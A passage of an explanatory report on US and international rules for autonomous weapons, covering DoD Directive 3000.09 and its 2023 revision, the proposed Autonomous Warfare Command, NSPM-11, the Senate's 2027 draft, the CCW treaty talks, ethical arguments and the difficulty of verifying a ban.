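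A refusal trained into a model applies wherever the model is used, including on classified networks the developer cannot see, and takes effect without anyone contacting the developer. But a request often doesn't show how the answer will be used. If an officer asks the model to rank twelve vehicles by the threat they pose, the ranking may go to a human analyst or straight to a drone. Refusing such requests would make the model useless for much ordinary military work, but always answering them might mean helping to run an autonomous weapon. The Pentagon can also reject a model that refuses too often, and under the D.C. Circuit's ruling it can treat the developer's training as a reason to exclude the company.

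A law could bind the Pentagon whichever model it bought. It would also answer Thayer's objection, because elected representatives would have set the limit. Congress could require a person to approve each attack on people while allowing automatic defence against missiles. The law would still be hard to enforce, because much of the evidence would be classified, and legislators could weaken it later. But under "all lawful uses", the law is the main limit on what the military does with AI, and the most detailed US rule on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon directive that the Pentagon can rewrite.

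## The Pentagon's rule on human judgment and its plans for autonomous warfare

Directive 3000.09 does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop, though people often say it does, including some who work for the Pentagon. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, said that under existing policy "we don't have the authority to have a human out of the loop." CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* calls this "simply wrong". In June 2026 an unnamed official made the same mistake, claiming in a statement quoted by NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop".

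Neither the 2012 version of the Pentagon's rule nor the 2023 revision contains the words "in the loop". The rule allows the Pentagon to build and use a weapon that on its own selects and attacks targets, including people, if senior officials approve the weapon first. Some autonomous weapons do not need that approval.

### Two reviews, four exemptions and a waiver

Engineers have to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to meet the standard of appropriate human judgment. Both also need realistic testing, trained operators and a display that shows what the weapon will do and what the operator has to do.

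Most autonomous weapons also have to pass two senior reviews. If the US military wanted to develop the drone in the valley that attacks radars without asking anyone, the Department of Defense's 2023 text would require these steps:

1. Before formal development, two under secretaries (for policy and for research) and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff examine the design. The drone must finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intends, and otherwise stop or ask for more input. The officials also check that the design accounts for risks to anyone who is not a target, and that lawyers have done a preliminary review.
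2. Engineers test the drone in realistic conditions, against an enemy who takes countermeasures.
3. Before the drone enters service, the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and the vice chairman review it again. They look at the test results, the training and a full legal review, and at whether engineers can correct its software quickly.
4. Later changes need more tests. If the drone's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures become substantially different from what the officials approved, it needs both reviews again.

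A weapon can meet the directive's requirements and still sometimes hit the wrong target. Under the directive, the military is to reduce that risk "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The directive sets no numerical limit. The under secretary for research oversees the setting of minimum thresholds and also helps decide whether a weapon may enter development.

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior reviews, as is equipment that uses non-lethal means, such as jamming, against objects. The exemption also covers supervised defences against attacks that are too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one, whether the defences protect bases, ships and vehicles with people in them or uncrewed vehicles and vessels. These defences may fire automatically only at objects such as missiles and drones. An autonomous weapon that targets people has to go through the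 reviews, unless the deputy defense secretary waives them because of an urgent military need.

Outsiders cannot tell how strict the reviews are. A 2019 report to Congress found that no weapon was known to have gone through one, according to Human Rights Watch (2023). An official who briefed campaigners in January 2023 would not discuss individual weapons, and the Pentagon gave DefenseScoop the same answer (*After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023). The reviews may be so demanding that nobody applies, but the exemptions could also explain why no reviews are known. Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous depends on how the military *intends* to use it. Just Security reports that some weapons in service can act autonomously but are classed as semi-autonomous only because policy restricts their use. A commander who wants to use such a weapon's full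 abilities is supposed to get approval first.

### What changed in 2023

Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, annotated its replacement in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023). The new text ran to 24 pages instead of 15 and added a flowchart and a working group to guide weapons through the review. Experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that it imposed no major new limits but turned a vague review into one that officials could carry out. Michael Horowitz, who led the revision at the Pentagon, called it "not a major policy change", Breaking Defense reported. Klare (2023), in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, thought the revision seemed designed to help bring autonomous weapons into service. That can be true even without a major policy change, since a clear procedure is easier to get through.

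Some of the smaller changes are more interesting than the flowchart.

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| What testing must achieve | "Ensure" that the weapon works as expected | Provide "sufficient confidence" that it does |
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time and area |
| A semi-autonomous drone that loses its radio link | Must not select new targets by itself | No separate rule |
| Supervised defences that skip senior review | Those protecting crewed bases and vehicles | Also those protecting uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
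| Changes to an approved weapon | New tests | New tests, and new senior reviews if the change is substantial |
| AI | No separate rules | Ethical principles, and tests that the AI is robust and quick to reprogram |
| Emergency waiver | Cannot cover the legal review | No such exception, though another clause still requires legal reviews |

The Department of Defense's 2012 text included a rule, since deleted, for drones that lose their link to the operator, a problem that drone pilots now face in Ukraine. An American drone whose link failed could finish attacking a target that its operator had already chosen, but could not look for another. Under the 2023 version, a drone built to look for another target still needs senior approval because it is autonomous. But the 2023 version no longer includes the plain instruction about lost links, which an engineer could follow without asking what anyone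 intended.

Human Rights Watch also noted that the directive's requirement that weapons allow human judgment changed from "shall" in 2012 to "will" in 2023. This probably matters little, because the 2012 version already used "will" for its testing requirements. The change from "ensure" to "sufficient confidence" matters more. The new wording is more accurate, because no amount of testing can guarantee how a weapon will behave, but it also gives officials in a hurry more room to decide that they have tested enough.

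### Speed, mass and cost

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years. Hicks wanted them "small, smart, cheap and many", to offset China's advantage in "mass". Bajak (2023), in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, wrote that the deadline would also force officials to decide sooner which weapons they trusted to act alone. Replicator reportedly delivered only hundreds of systems by its deadline.

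In a much larger plan, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed on 30 September 2026 an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer to bring together the military's scattered drone programmes (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Officials complained that the Pentagon buys equipment too slowly to keep up with technology (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). Each armed service will set up its own branch of the command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

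The team setting up the command is called Project Agincourt, after the 1415 battle in which English archers beat a larger French army. Under a 30 November memo, the team must have a nominee for commander ready for the president by 7 January and the command partly working by 1 October 2027. A new command of this kind needs an act of Congress. If Congress does not pass one, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary," according to the memo.

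The command's approved mission includes all three official reasons in the phrase "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". None of them requires a weapon that chooses its own targets, since remotely piloted drones can also be cheap and plentiful. But pilots are expensive and scarce. If the command wanted 10,000 drones in the air at once, with one pilot each, it would need 10,000 pilots on every shift. If each operator handled 20 drones, it would need only 500, but each drone would get an average of three seconds of attention a minute. A plan to buy that many drones is therefore, in practice, also a plan to give them more autonomy, even if nobody has decided that they should select targets.

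Fast production also makes it harder to complete reviews in time. Suppose engineers retrain a drone's recognition software every month and a senior review takes three months. If every new version needed a review, the software in service would always be several versions behind. The directive avoids this by requiring a new review only for substantial changes, but this gives everyone involved a reason to call a change minor.

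### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on AI in national security. It blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy that hampered the pace of AI adoption" and says rivals use autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to issue an updated directive, which officials must review every year.

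NSPM-11 leaves the contents of the update almost entirely open. The new directive has to respect the chain of command and fit the memorandum's general policy, which calls for faster adoption but also for reliable and controllable AI. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". If this applies to a drone in flight, it would require a person on the loop and rule out drones that fly without a radio link. The Pentagon could just as easily read the definition as requiring only the ability to fix the software between missions.

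The deadline was 3 September. No revised directive was public by early December. The Pentagon may have finished one without releasing it, but the 2023 text remains the latest public version.

Horowitz, who has since left the Pentagon, expected an update anyway and sees more continuity than change in the memorandum, though he says everything depends on what the new directive contains (Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*). He told NOTUS that he was not especially worried, because he trusts the military to put reliability first. Commanders do not want to use weapons that might hit their own troops, but that does not always keep faulty weapons out of combat. The Army sent Patriot to war in 2003 with a fault that its testers had already found.

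Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, was more concerned. A week after the memorandum, he wrote to Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment (Gallego, 2026). He had received no reply when NOTUS spoke to him soon afterwards. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, raised the opposite concern, that new technology can make a policy out of date within six months. The annual review addresses that concern, but it also creates a yearly opportunity to loosen the rules.

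An update could also make the directive stricter. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. The 2023 directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so its coverage of Maven is doubtful. If Maven counted as a weapon but a person still chose each target, it would be semi-autonomous and exempt from the senior reviews. It would still have to meet the testing requirements, including new tests whenever a developer replaced the model.

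### The Senate's draft for 2027

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defence authorisation act on 10 June, five days after Trump signed the memorandum. The draft largely accepts lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). But it would also write some existing limits into law and add new ones.

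| Subject | Senate committee's draft | 2023 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Planning attacks with AI | Requires appropriate levels of human judgment | Covers only weapon systems |
| Stopping a weapon | Supervision, a way to intervene and a fail-safe for manual control | A general principle that people can deactivate AI that misbehaves |
| Records | The data and logic behind each choice of target | Technology that staff can audit |
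| Incidents | A central store of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses | Data collection after fielding, but no central store |
| Tests and senior review | Makes them law | Requires them as policy |
| Nuclear weapons | Bans AI from any decision to launch or detonate one | Not covered |

The clause on supervision could have the greatest effect. Under a strict reading, a person would have to supervise every autonomous weapon and be able to intervene. That would prohibit anything like the Russian drones over Zaporizhzhia, which had no antenna to receive an operator's commands. But the clause could also be read to require only a radio and a stop button, and a drone could then continue on its own once jamming made both useless. Congress could settle this with one sentence on what a weapon must do when it loses contact with its operator, similar to the one the Pentagon deleted in 2023.

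The record of incidents may be the most useful part. Nobody knows how many wrong shots Patriot operators prevented by hesitating, and recording near misses would start to provide that count for newer weapons. The testing clause has a practical weakness because it relies on the Pentagon's office for operational testing, whose funding would fall by two-thirds under the department's own budget request.

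The nuclear clause covers the decision to launch but not the choice of targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had tried to include in a separate bill. Like most governments' promises on this issue, it also leaves out the software that warns of an attack.

The same draft that would restrain the Pentagon would also create a command for robotics and autonomous systems, an idea that Hegseth announced almost four months later. In mid-June the bill had not yet reached the Senate floor, and the committee's wording will have no legal force unless the House and Senate both pass it. Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, wants Congress to write the revised directive into law once the Pentagon issues it. That would stop a later defense secretary from weakening the rules, but it would also preserve any weaknesses in the revision. The Senate draft is safer in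 this respect because it starts from the 2023 review process, whose text is public.

### How much judgment is appropriate?

The Senate draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", but NOTUS notes that it does not specify what that judgment would look like. American officials have long defended this flexibility, and they have a point. A ship's crew with five seconds to stop a missile cannot study each shot, while a decision to bomb a house should take far longer. A single rule strict enough for bombing decisions would leave the ship defenceless.

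Human Rights Watch objects that neither version of the directive defines an appropriate level of human judgment or identifies who decides what that level is. The objection about who decides is only partly fair, because three senior officials have to confirm that a reviewed weapon allows enough judgment. It is much less clear who decides for weapons exempt from review, or for the way crews use any weapon from day to day.

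The missing definition is a serious gap, since the directive also sets no maximum for the area a weapon may search or for how long. One commander might release a drone to attack tanks in a two-kilometre square for ten minutes, and another might release it over a twenty-kilometre square for a whole day. Both have exercised judgment, and both drones stay within the time and area their commanders intended. But the second drone searches 100 times the area for 144 times as long, so if civilian vehicles that resemble tanks turn up at the same steady rate per square kilometre, it will meet about 14,400 times as many of them.

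Because the standard depends on circumstances, an enemy's actions can change what it requires. If a rival's drones start finding and striking targets within seconds, officials could reasonably conclude that the appropriate moment for human judgment is the evening before an attack, when a commander decides where to send the swarm. This would greatly reduce human involvement without breaking or changing the rule.

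The Pentagon could keep the flexibility and still make such a change visible. When officials approve a weapon, they could record the largest area, longest time, kinds of target and number of attacks that a commander may authorise at once. A missile defence system and a tank-hunting drone would get very different limits, and anyone who wanted to relax a limit would have to ask for approval. The limits would probably have to stay secret, since an enemy who knew them could wait for the time limit to run out. Congress could check them, but the public would still have to trust the Pentagon that they existed.

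## The campaign for a treaty requiring human control

The Pentagon's limits on autonomous weapons do not bind Russia or China, and the Pentagon can relax them at any time, so many governments and campaigners want a treaty. The main campaign group is Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that Human Rights Watch co-founded in 2012. Supporters argue that using weapons which choose their own targets will break the law of war, leave nobody responsible for wrongful deaths and violate the dignity of the people killed.

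### Distinction and proportionality

The rule of *distinction* allows attacks only on combatants and military objects. Software can recognise a tank fairly well, but it has much more trouble with people, because the law protects soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. A man crouching with a rifle beside him may be about to shoot or surrender. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, explains why it finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of breaking that law.

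Some objects are difficult too, because their status can change. A civilian bus, unlike a military radar, is a military target only while it serves a military purpose, such as carrying troops. If a drone is launched at noon to find the bus and the troops get off ten minutes later, it may hit a bus full of commuters. The ICRC would therefore let autonomous weapons attack only objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships.

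*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker expects. Armed forces have long used software to estimate how many people a bomb would kill. But the law gives no formula for weighing civilian lives against military advantage, and the advantage depends on plans that the weapon may have no information about. Suppose a radar stands beside a house with four people inside. If destroying it would let fifty aircraft pass safely that night, a commander might lawfully accept the risk to the house. If headquarters then cancels the raid, destroying the radar gains almost nothing, and the same four deaths would be excessive. A drone that has lost its radio link would not receive word of the cancellation, and its sensors would detect the same radar and house as before.

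Opponents of a treaty usually reply that a commander can do the weighing before launch and give the drone simple rules, such as attacking only before midnight and only radars with no building within 200 metres. That is convincing in a desert or at sea, but in a town the commander would have to foresee far too much. Opponents also point out that the law of war already forbids indiscriminate and disproportionate attacks, whatever the weapon. Austria answers that without common rules each country will interpret the existing law in its own way. The legal argument is a good case for restricting where autonomous weapons operate and what they attack, but a weak one for banning them all.

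### Who answers for a wrongful death?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that a war can be fought justly only if somebody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. Suppose an autonomous weapon kills surrendering soldiers. Its programmers could not predict what it would do and may have warned that it could make mistakes. The commander did not choose those victims. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that nobody could fairly be blamed, so using such a weapon would be wrong.

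Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that commanders are responsible for the weapons they choose to use. A commander who knows that a drone confuses tractors with tanks and releases it over farmland has acted recklessly, even though the drone picked the tractor. Some errors can't be foreseen, but that is also true of ordinary weapons, as when a missile's fin jams and it lands on a house. If a drone's software often makes strange errors, releasing it is reckless. Sparrow's gap is therefore smaller than it appears, although proving what a commander knew about a program's weaknesses could be very hard.

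Another worry is that the wrong person takes the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for this. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, the human nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for its failures and protect the people who designed it. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly the plane themselves. Much of the blame fell on them, although the automation had left them little practice for such an emergency.

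The Army board that recommended a reprimand for the Patriot officer in 2003 may have done the same thing. A treaty could make this more common if it required a person to approve each strike but gave that person only twenty seconds and no independent evidence. To avoid this, investigators would also have to examine the officials who set the pace and bought the software.

### Would the dignity argument also rule out missiles and mines?

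In 2013 Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, argued that letting machines decide whom to kill treats people as objects. Unlike the legal argument, this objection would still apply if the machines never made a mistake. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has called such weapons "morally repugnant and politically unacceptable", according to Human Rights Watch.

One objection is that a missile does not understand the value of a life either. Supporters can answer that a person decided to fire the missile at that target. Nobody makes such a decision about the person who steps on a mine, so supporters who apply the argument consistently must also oppose anti-personnel mines. The ICRC seems to accept this. It proposes to ban weapons set off by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, which is almost exactly how the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines defines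 them.

Artillery is harder to reconcile with the argument from dignity. Gunners who shell a wood kill soldiers they never saw and did not choose individually, yet few people consider this a special insult to the victims' dignity. Anyone who condemns the drone but accepts the shelling has to believe that it is worse for a machine to select people by their characteristics than for a shell to hit them by chance. Many people have this intuition, but others don't. The argument also hardly applies to a drone that attacks a radar with nobody in it.

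### Could robots behave better than soldiers?

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, argues that machines might eventually obey the law of war better than people do. Soldiers commit crimes out of fear, anger and revenge. A robot has no need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until somebody shoots at it. Arkin cites a 2006 US Army survey in Iraq in which fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect, and about a tenth admitted mistreating them. He proposes an "ethical governor", a program that checks each planned attack against the law and blocks any that would break it.

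Arkin is right to compare robots with real soldiers instead of ideal ones. But the governor relies on the robot's sensors to apply the law. If the robot misidentifies a surrendering man as a fighter, the governor will approve the attack. It would also enforce whatever rules its owners wrote, even rules that allowed a massacre, which soldiers sometimes refuse to carry out.

An army could also get most of these benefits without removing the human. A remotely piloted robot can also hold its fire until it is shot at, and a governor could block a pilot's unlawful shots as easily as a machine's. Arkin himself has supported a moratorium on these weapons until they can match soldiers' conduct.

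### Ban some weapons and regulate the rest

Most treaty supporters favour a *two-tier* approach. In Human Rights Watch's version, states would ban autonomous weapons that target people and any weapons that by their nature work without meaningful human control. They would allow other autonomous weapons only under rules that ensure such control. The table applies this version to some weapons and software already in use, and adds the ICRC's proposal to limit targets to objects that are military by nature.

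| System | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Aegis firing automatically at missiles | Allowed, with rules |
| Harpy hunting for military radars | Allowed if its users limit the area and time |
| Lupynis following a truck its pilot chose | Probably outside the treaty, because a person chose the target |
| Molniya choosing a target at a petrol station | Banned, because the station was not military by nature |
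| Ukraine's reported 2024 test against soldiers | Banned, because the drones attacked people |
| Lavender | Not covered, because it is not a weapon |

The ban on targeting people would apply only to weapons that search for people, so a drone that searches for tanks would remain legal even though it kills their crews. A bigger weakness, as the table shows, is that the treaty would not cover Lavender, the software that reportedly marked 37,000 people as potential targets.

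### How the draft lost some of its rules

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts especially cruel or indiscriminate weapons. In 1995 the parties agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people, before any army had used them widely. But they decide by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal.

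In 2023 the parties asked the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) to write the "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether it would be binding. The group met for 30 days over three years. In its December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (2025), it provisionally agreed that these weapons need "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Commanders would exercise that control partly by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. Like the Pentagon's directive, the draft set no maximum for any of these.

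The experts adopted a weaker text in the early hours of 5 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on changes. A week later, at a meeting to prepare for the convention's review conference, other governments described what the text was missing (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, automatic transcript).

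| Subject | Earlier drafts | Text of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | Judgment and control needed | Kept |
| Weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit | Banned | Weakened, according to Brazil |
| Predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability | Required | Removed |
| Ethics | Commanders should take ethics into account | Removed |
| New legal review after a major change to a weapon | Included | Left out, according to France |

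Losing traceability is serious because investigators need a record of what a weapon did before they can decide who was responsible. The missing reviews also matter because retraining may change what a drone attacks.

The text does define the weapons, after governments had failed for a decade to agree on a definition. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said the definition depends on what a weapon "is capable of" and not on its purpose, according to the United Nations transcript of that session. On this reading, a drone that can choose its own targets would count as autonomous even if its operators approve every strike. The same drone could count as semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's categories.

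### Where the main governments stand

| Government | What it wanted in 2026 | Its argument |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Voluntary norms and several more years of expert work | Experts still need to clarify how existing law applies |
| Russia | No new bans, with each state choosing its own form of human control | Existing law is enough, and the weapons may reduce harm |
| China | New rules that everyone accepts | The convention should keep developing rules for new technology |
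| India | More discussion and exchanges of national practice | Rules should not stigmatise technology, and countries face different threats |
| Austria, Brazil, Mexico and others | Negotiations on a binding protocol | More than ten years of discussion is enough |

China's position is vaguer than it looks in the table. In 2022 it proposed banning only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. To meet its definition, a weapon must, among other things, be impossible to switch off once it has started. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so China would give up very little.

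Support for a treaty has grown quickly. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*. A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties. The convention's parties decide by consensus, so this majority cannot decide anything on its own.

The UN General Assembly can pass resolutions by majority vote, but they are not binding. It voted 152 to 4 in December 2023 to stress the urgency of dealing with autonomous weapons, 166 to 3 for a second resolution in 2024, and 164 to 6 for a third in 2025. Russia voted against all three. The United States supported the first two and opposed the third. In October 2026, 163 states backed the latest resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Many of these states also want negotiations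 to stay within the convention, so voting for a resolution does not always mean supporting a treaty without the great powers.

### The review conference of November 2026

The convention's parties met in Geneva for five days in November to decide what to do with the experts' text. Guterres asked them in a video message to move towards a binding treaty with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", as reported by Deen (2026), in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal changed during the week:

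1. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028.
2. By Thursday evening, "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol".
3. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text on the screen proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Whether it would be binding was left for later.
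4. Russia reportedly still objected. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Løvold works for Lex International, a foundation that funds work towards a treaty, and the meetings were closed, so this is partly an advocate's account of what delegates said. But JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) confirms that the experts will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument, and that governments will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. Switzerland, which presided, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to start negotiating binding rules.

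Both descriptions are defensible, because the experts now have to produce an instrument, but any government can still stop it from becoming law. Supporters could avoid the veto by negotiating elsewhere. Campaigners did this with anti-personnel mines, and most countries joined the resulting treaty, but the United States, Russia, China and India never did. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left it, citing the threat from Russia. Singapore warned in September that a treaty without the countries that build autonomous weapons would hardly be effective. Such a treaty might still discourage sales and make the weapons less respectable, as the mine treaty did, but it would not stop the armies most likely to use them.

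### Why inspectors could miss a software change

A treaty would be difficult to enforce even if every country signed it. Inspectors can count missile silos, and a government needs months to build a new one. But an autonomous drone may look exactly like one that waits for human approval, and a software update can turn one into the other in minutes.

If a country had 10,000 drones and one in a hundred ran banned software, inspectors who examined 300 at random would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the banned copies. But the country could load the permitted version before the inspectors arrived and restore the banned one after they left. Inspectors would also need to read the code, which governments regard as a military secret. Turkey said in September that nothing in the experts' text should require states to share source code or training data.

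Slow detection makes it tempting to break an agreement, as the model of two rivals showed. States still sometimes sign treaties without inspections. The ban on blinding lasers has none and has largely held, probably because such lasers are not very useful. The 1972 ban on biological weapons also has none, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme despite it. Autonomy is very useful to an army facing jamming, so the biological weapons ban seems the more relevant example.

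Partial remedies would make cheating harder or less dangerous without preventing it.

| Remedy | How it could help | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed logs | They record the software version, the target and who approved the attack | The owner can refuse to hand them over, and a log on board may be destroyed with the drone |
| Design limits | A timer disarms the warhead, or the seeker detects only radar signals | A timer may itself be software, and a camera can find almost any target |
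| Agreed conduct | Rivals keep armed drones away from a border and call each other after an accident | Either side can drop the rules once a war starts |

Logs are most useful to a government that wants to check its own forces, as the US Senate's draft bill would require. Design limits are easier for outsiders to check, at least after an attack. In Zaporizhzhia, investigators knew that no operator had controlled the Molniyas because they found no antennas in the wreckage. Rules of conduct are the easiest to start with, because neither side has to reveal its code and both can see a drone cross a line. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar agreement in 1972 to stop their warships and aircraft from harassing each other at sea, and it lasted through the rest of the Cold War. None of these remedies would show that a person approved every strike.

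### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

On 20 November 2026, the day before the Geneva conference ended, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This sounded like a much bigger agreement, and Bessent called it one of the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia.

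Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. Trump said the two countries needed some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control", but did not include Bessent's specific promise about military decisions. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, describes the promise more narrowly, as covering major military decisions, and notes that neither side has explained how it would work. Joe Biden and Xi's 2024 commitment covered only nuclear weapons, but both governments included it in their written accounts of the meeting.

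Even Bessent's broader version would allow a commander to release a swarm in the morning, or an officer to approve a name in twenty seconds, because both are involved in the decision to attack. The United States could make this promise in Shenzhen and oppose a binding treaty in Geneva the same week without contradicting itself. For the promise to restrict either army, the two governments would have to write down which decisions it covers and until what point a person must be able to refuse.
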